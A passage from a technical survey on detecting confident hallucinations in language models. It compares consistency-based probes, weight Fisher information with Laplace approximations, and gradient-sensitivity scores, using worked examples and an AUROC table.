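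A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to one of four options and splits the rest evenly has a consistency of 0.82 whether or not that option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.95 if the option is correct and 0.017 if it isn't. A model that had learned to detect its confident errors would output high confidence in the first case and low confidence in the second.

On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

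Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can learn which familiar kinds of question it gets wrong, but on other kinds it relies on how consistent its answers are. Copying the final logits doesn't explain this, because a probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy. They suggest that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from inside the model.

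These experiments give a reason to test trained detectors on unfamiliar subjects, though they don't establish a general limit because they used small models that answered without reasoning. The detector that Hu and colleagues built from weak directions transferred between two sets of trivia questions, but the sets may be too similar to show whether it would fail on unfamiliar subjects.

### The Fisher information of the weights

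Another approach asks how well the training data determined the weights. It also uses Fisher information, but with respect to the weights instead of the hidden state. For the last layer and one input, the gradient of ln pᵢ with respect to W is (eᵢ − p)hᵀ, where eᵢ has a 1 for token i and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the products of these gradients over the tokens gives

(diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ hhᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Its eigenvalues are all the products of an eigenvalue from one matrix and an eigenvalue from the other. Since hhᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖h‖², it only rescales the nonzero eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ. The effective rank therefore depends only on p, not directly on W.

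In the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, diag(p) − ppᵀ has nonzero eigenvalues of 0.37 and 0.12, and ‖h‖² is 2, so the matrix for the weights has nonzero eigenvalues of 0.74 and 0.24. Its effective rank is 1.74, compared with 1.40 for F. For a single input, the matrix for the weights contains even less of the unembedding geometry than F does.

It becomes more useful when we add it up over the training data, because the sum records which hidden states the data included. A Laplace approximation uses this sum to estimate how uncertain the weights are. It replaces the single trained set of weights with a normal distribution centred on them. If the data have curvature λ along some direction in the space of weights, the variance in that direction is

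variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²),

where σ₀² is the variance before any data and β sets how much the data count.

Suppose a model has two tokens, and the difference between their rows is (4, 4). The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a logit gap of 4 and a top probability of 0.98. Suppose also that the training data contained many states along the first coordinate, so that βλ is 99 there, and none along the second. If σ₀² is 100, the variance v of the logit gap is 0.01 for the first state and 100 for the second. A standard way to average over the possible weights is to divide the gap by √(1 + πv/8). The top probability then stays at 0.98 for the first state but falls to 0.65 for the second.

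So high information means opposite things in the two settings. High information about the weights means that the observed training tokens left little doubt about the weights. F concerns the hidden state, which doesn't need to be estimated because the model has already computed it exactly. A large F shows only that the output is sensitive to that state, which is more typical when the model divides its probability between tokens.

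A Laplace estimate can separate two answers with equal confidence, but if it covers only the last layer, it can't separate two prompts with exactly the same h. It also measures how much data the model saw, so a misconception that was common in training would look well supported. A token predicted with 99% probability adds only about 4% as much information as an even split between two tokens, so facts the model has learned very well may appear to have little support.

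In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) make the calculation practical for larger networks by keeping only the few directions with the highest curvature. They also average the loss over the training data instead of summing it as usual, which stops the variance from shrinking as the dataset grows. On concrete-strength data, a network with about a million weights needed only three directions for its 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of the held-out measurements. With the usual sum, the intervals contained only about 60% even with 50 directions.

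Their only language model was a small network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With three directions and the averaged loss, the changes to the weights cut the number of valid molecules from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney before, notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot. The method also keeps the directions that the data determined best, so it leaves out directions such as the second coordinate in the example above, where the model had the least information.

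### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, test confident errors more directly. They suggest that many features of the network support a well-learned fact, so small changes to the weights hardly affect it. A confident error may instead rest on a few memorised patterns, which makes it fragile even though its probability is just as high. Measuring this curvature exactly would require too much computation, so they estimate it in three steps:

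1. Generate an answer and use a separate program to find the named entity in it, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. Add random noise to the input embeddings and calculate the gradient again.

The score is the length of the first gradient multiplied by (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For example, if the first gradient has length 2 and the angle is 60 degrees, the score is 1.

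To isolate confident errors, they sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC on this subset. Discrete semantic entropy counts how many answers share each meaning and ignores the answers' probabilities.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Best other method | Gradient sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 (semantic entropy) | 0.698 |
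| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 (asking the model) | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 (discrete semantic entropy) | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 (discrete semantic entropy) | 0.766 |

Gradient sensitivity ranked first in every row, but its lead was large only on SQuAD. The subset also seems to contain some uncertain answers. If the sampled answers to each question had agreed completely, discrete semantic entropy would have been about the same for every question, and its AUROC would have been close to 0.5. The AUROC reached 0.761 in one case, so the test doesn't fully isolate errors made with the same confidence as correct answers.

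The theory behind the score is incomplete too. Liew and colleagues derive the link to curvature by assuming that the first gradient is zero. But the length of that gradient is a factor in the score, so under this assumption the score would be zero for both facts and errors. Direct measurements support the link better than the derivation does. The largest curvature averaged 2.5 times as high for confident errors as for facts, and its correlation with the score was 0.855.

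When Liew and colleagues took the gradients from the unembedding matrix instead of the last transformer block, the AUROC on SQuAD fell from 0.69–0.77 to 0.46–0.55 across three models. This suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the weights before the readout, but the fall was smaller on TriviaQA, and the test covered all errors, including hesitant ones.

The method requires access to the weights and extra forward and backward passes for each answer, and it works only for answers that contain a named entity. Liew and colleagues report that varying the amount of noise makes a difference of less than 2%, but on SQuAD the AUROC for Llama-2-7B ranged from 0.692 to 0.798. They warn that the score may flag rare but true facts, because a model that has seen a fact only a few times may have memorised it in the same fragile way as an error.
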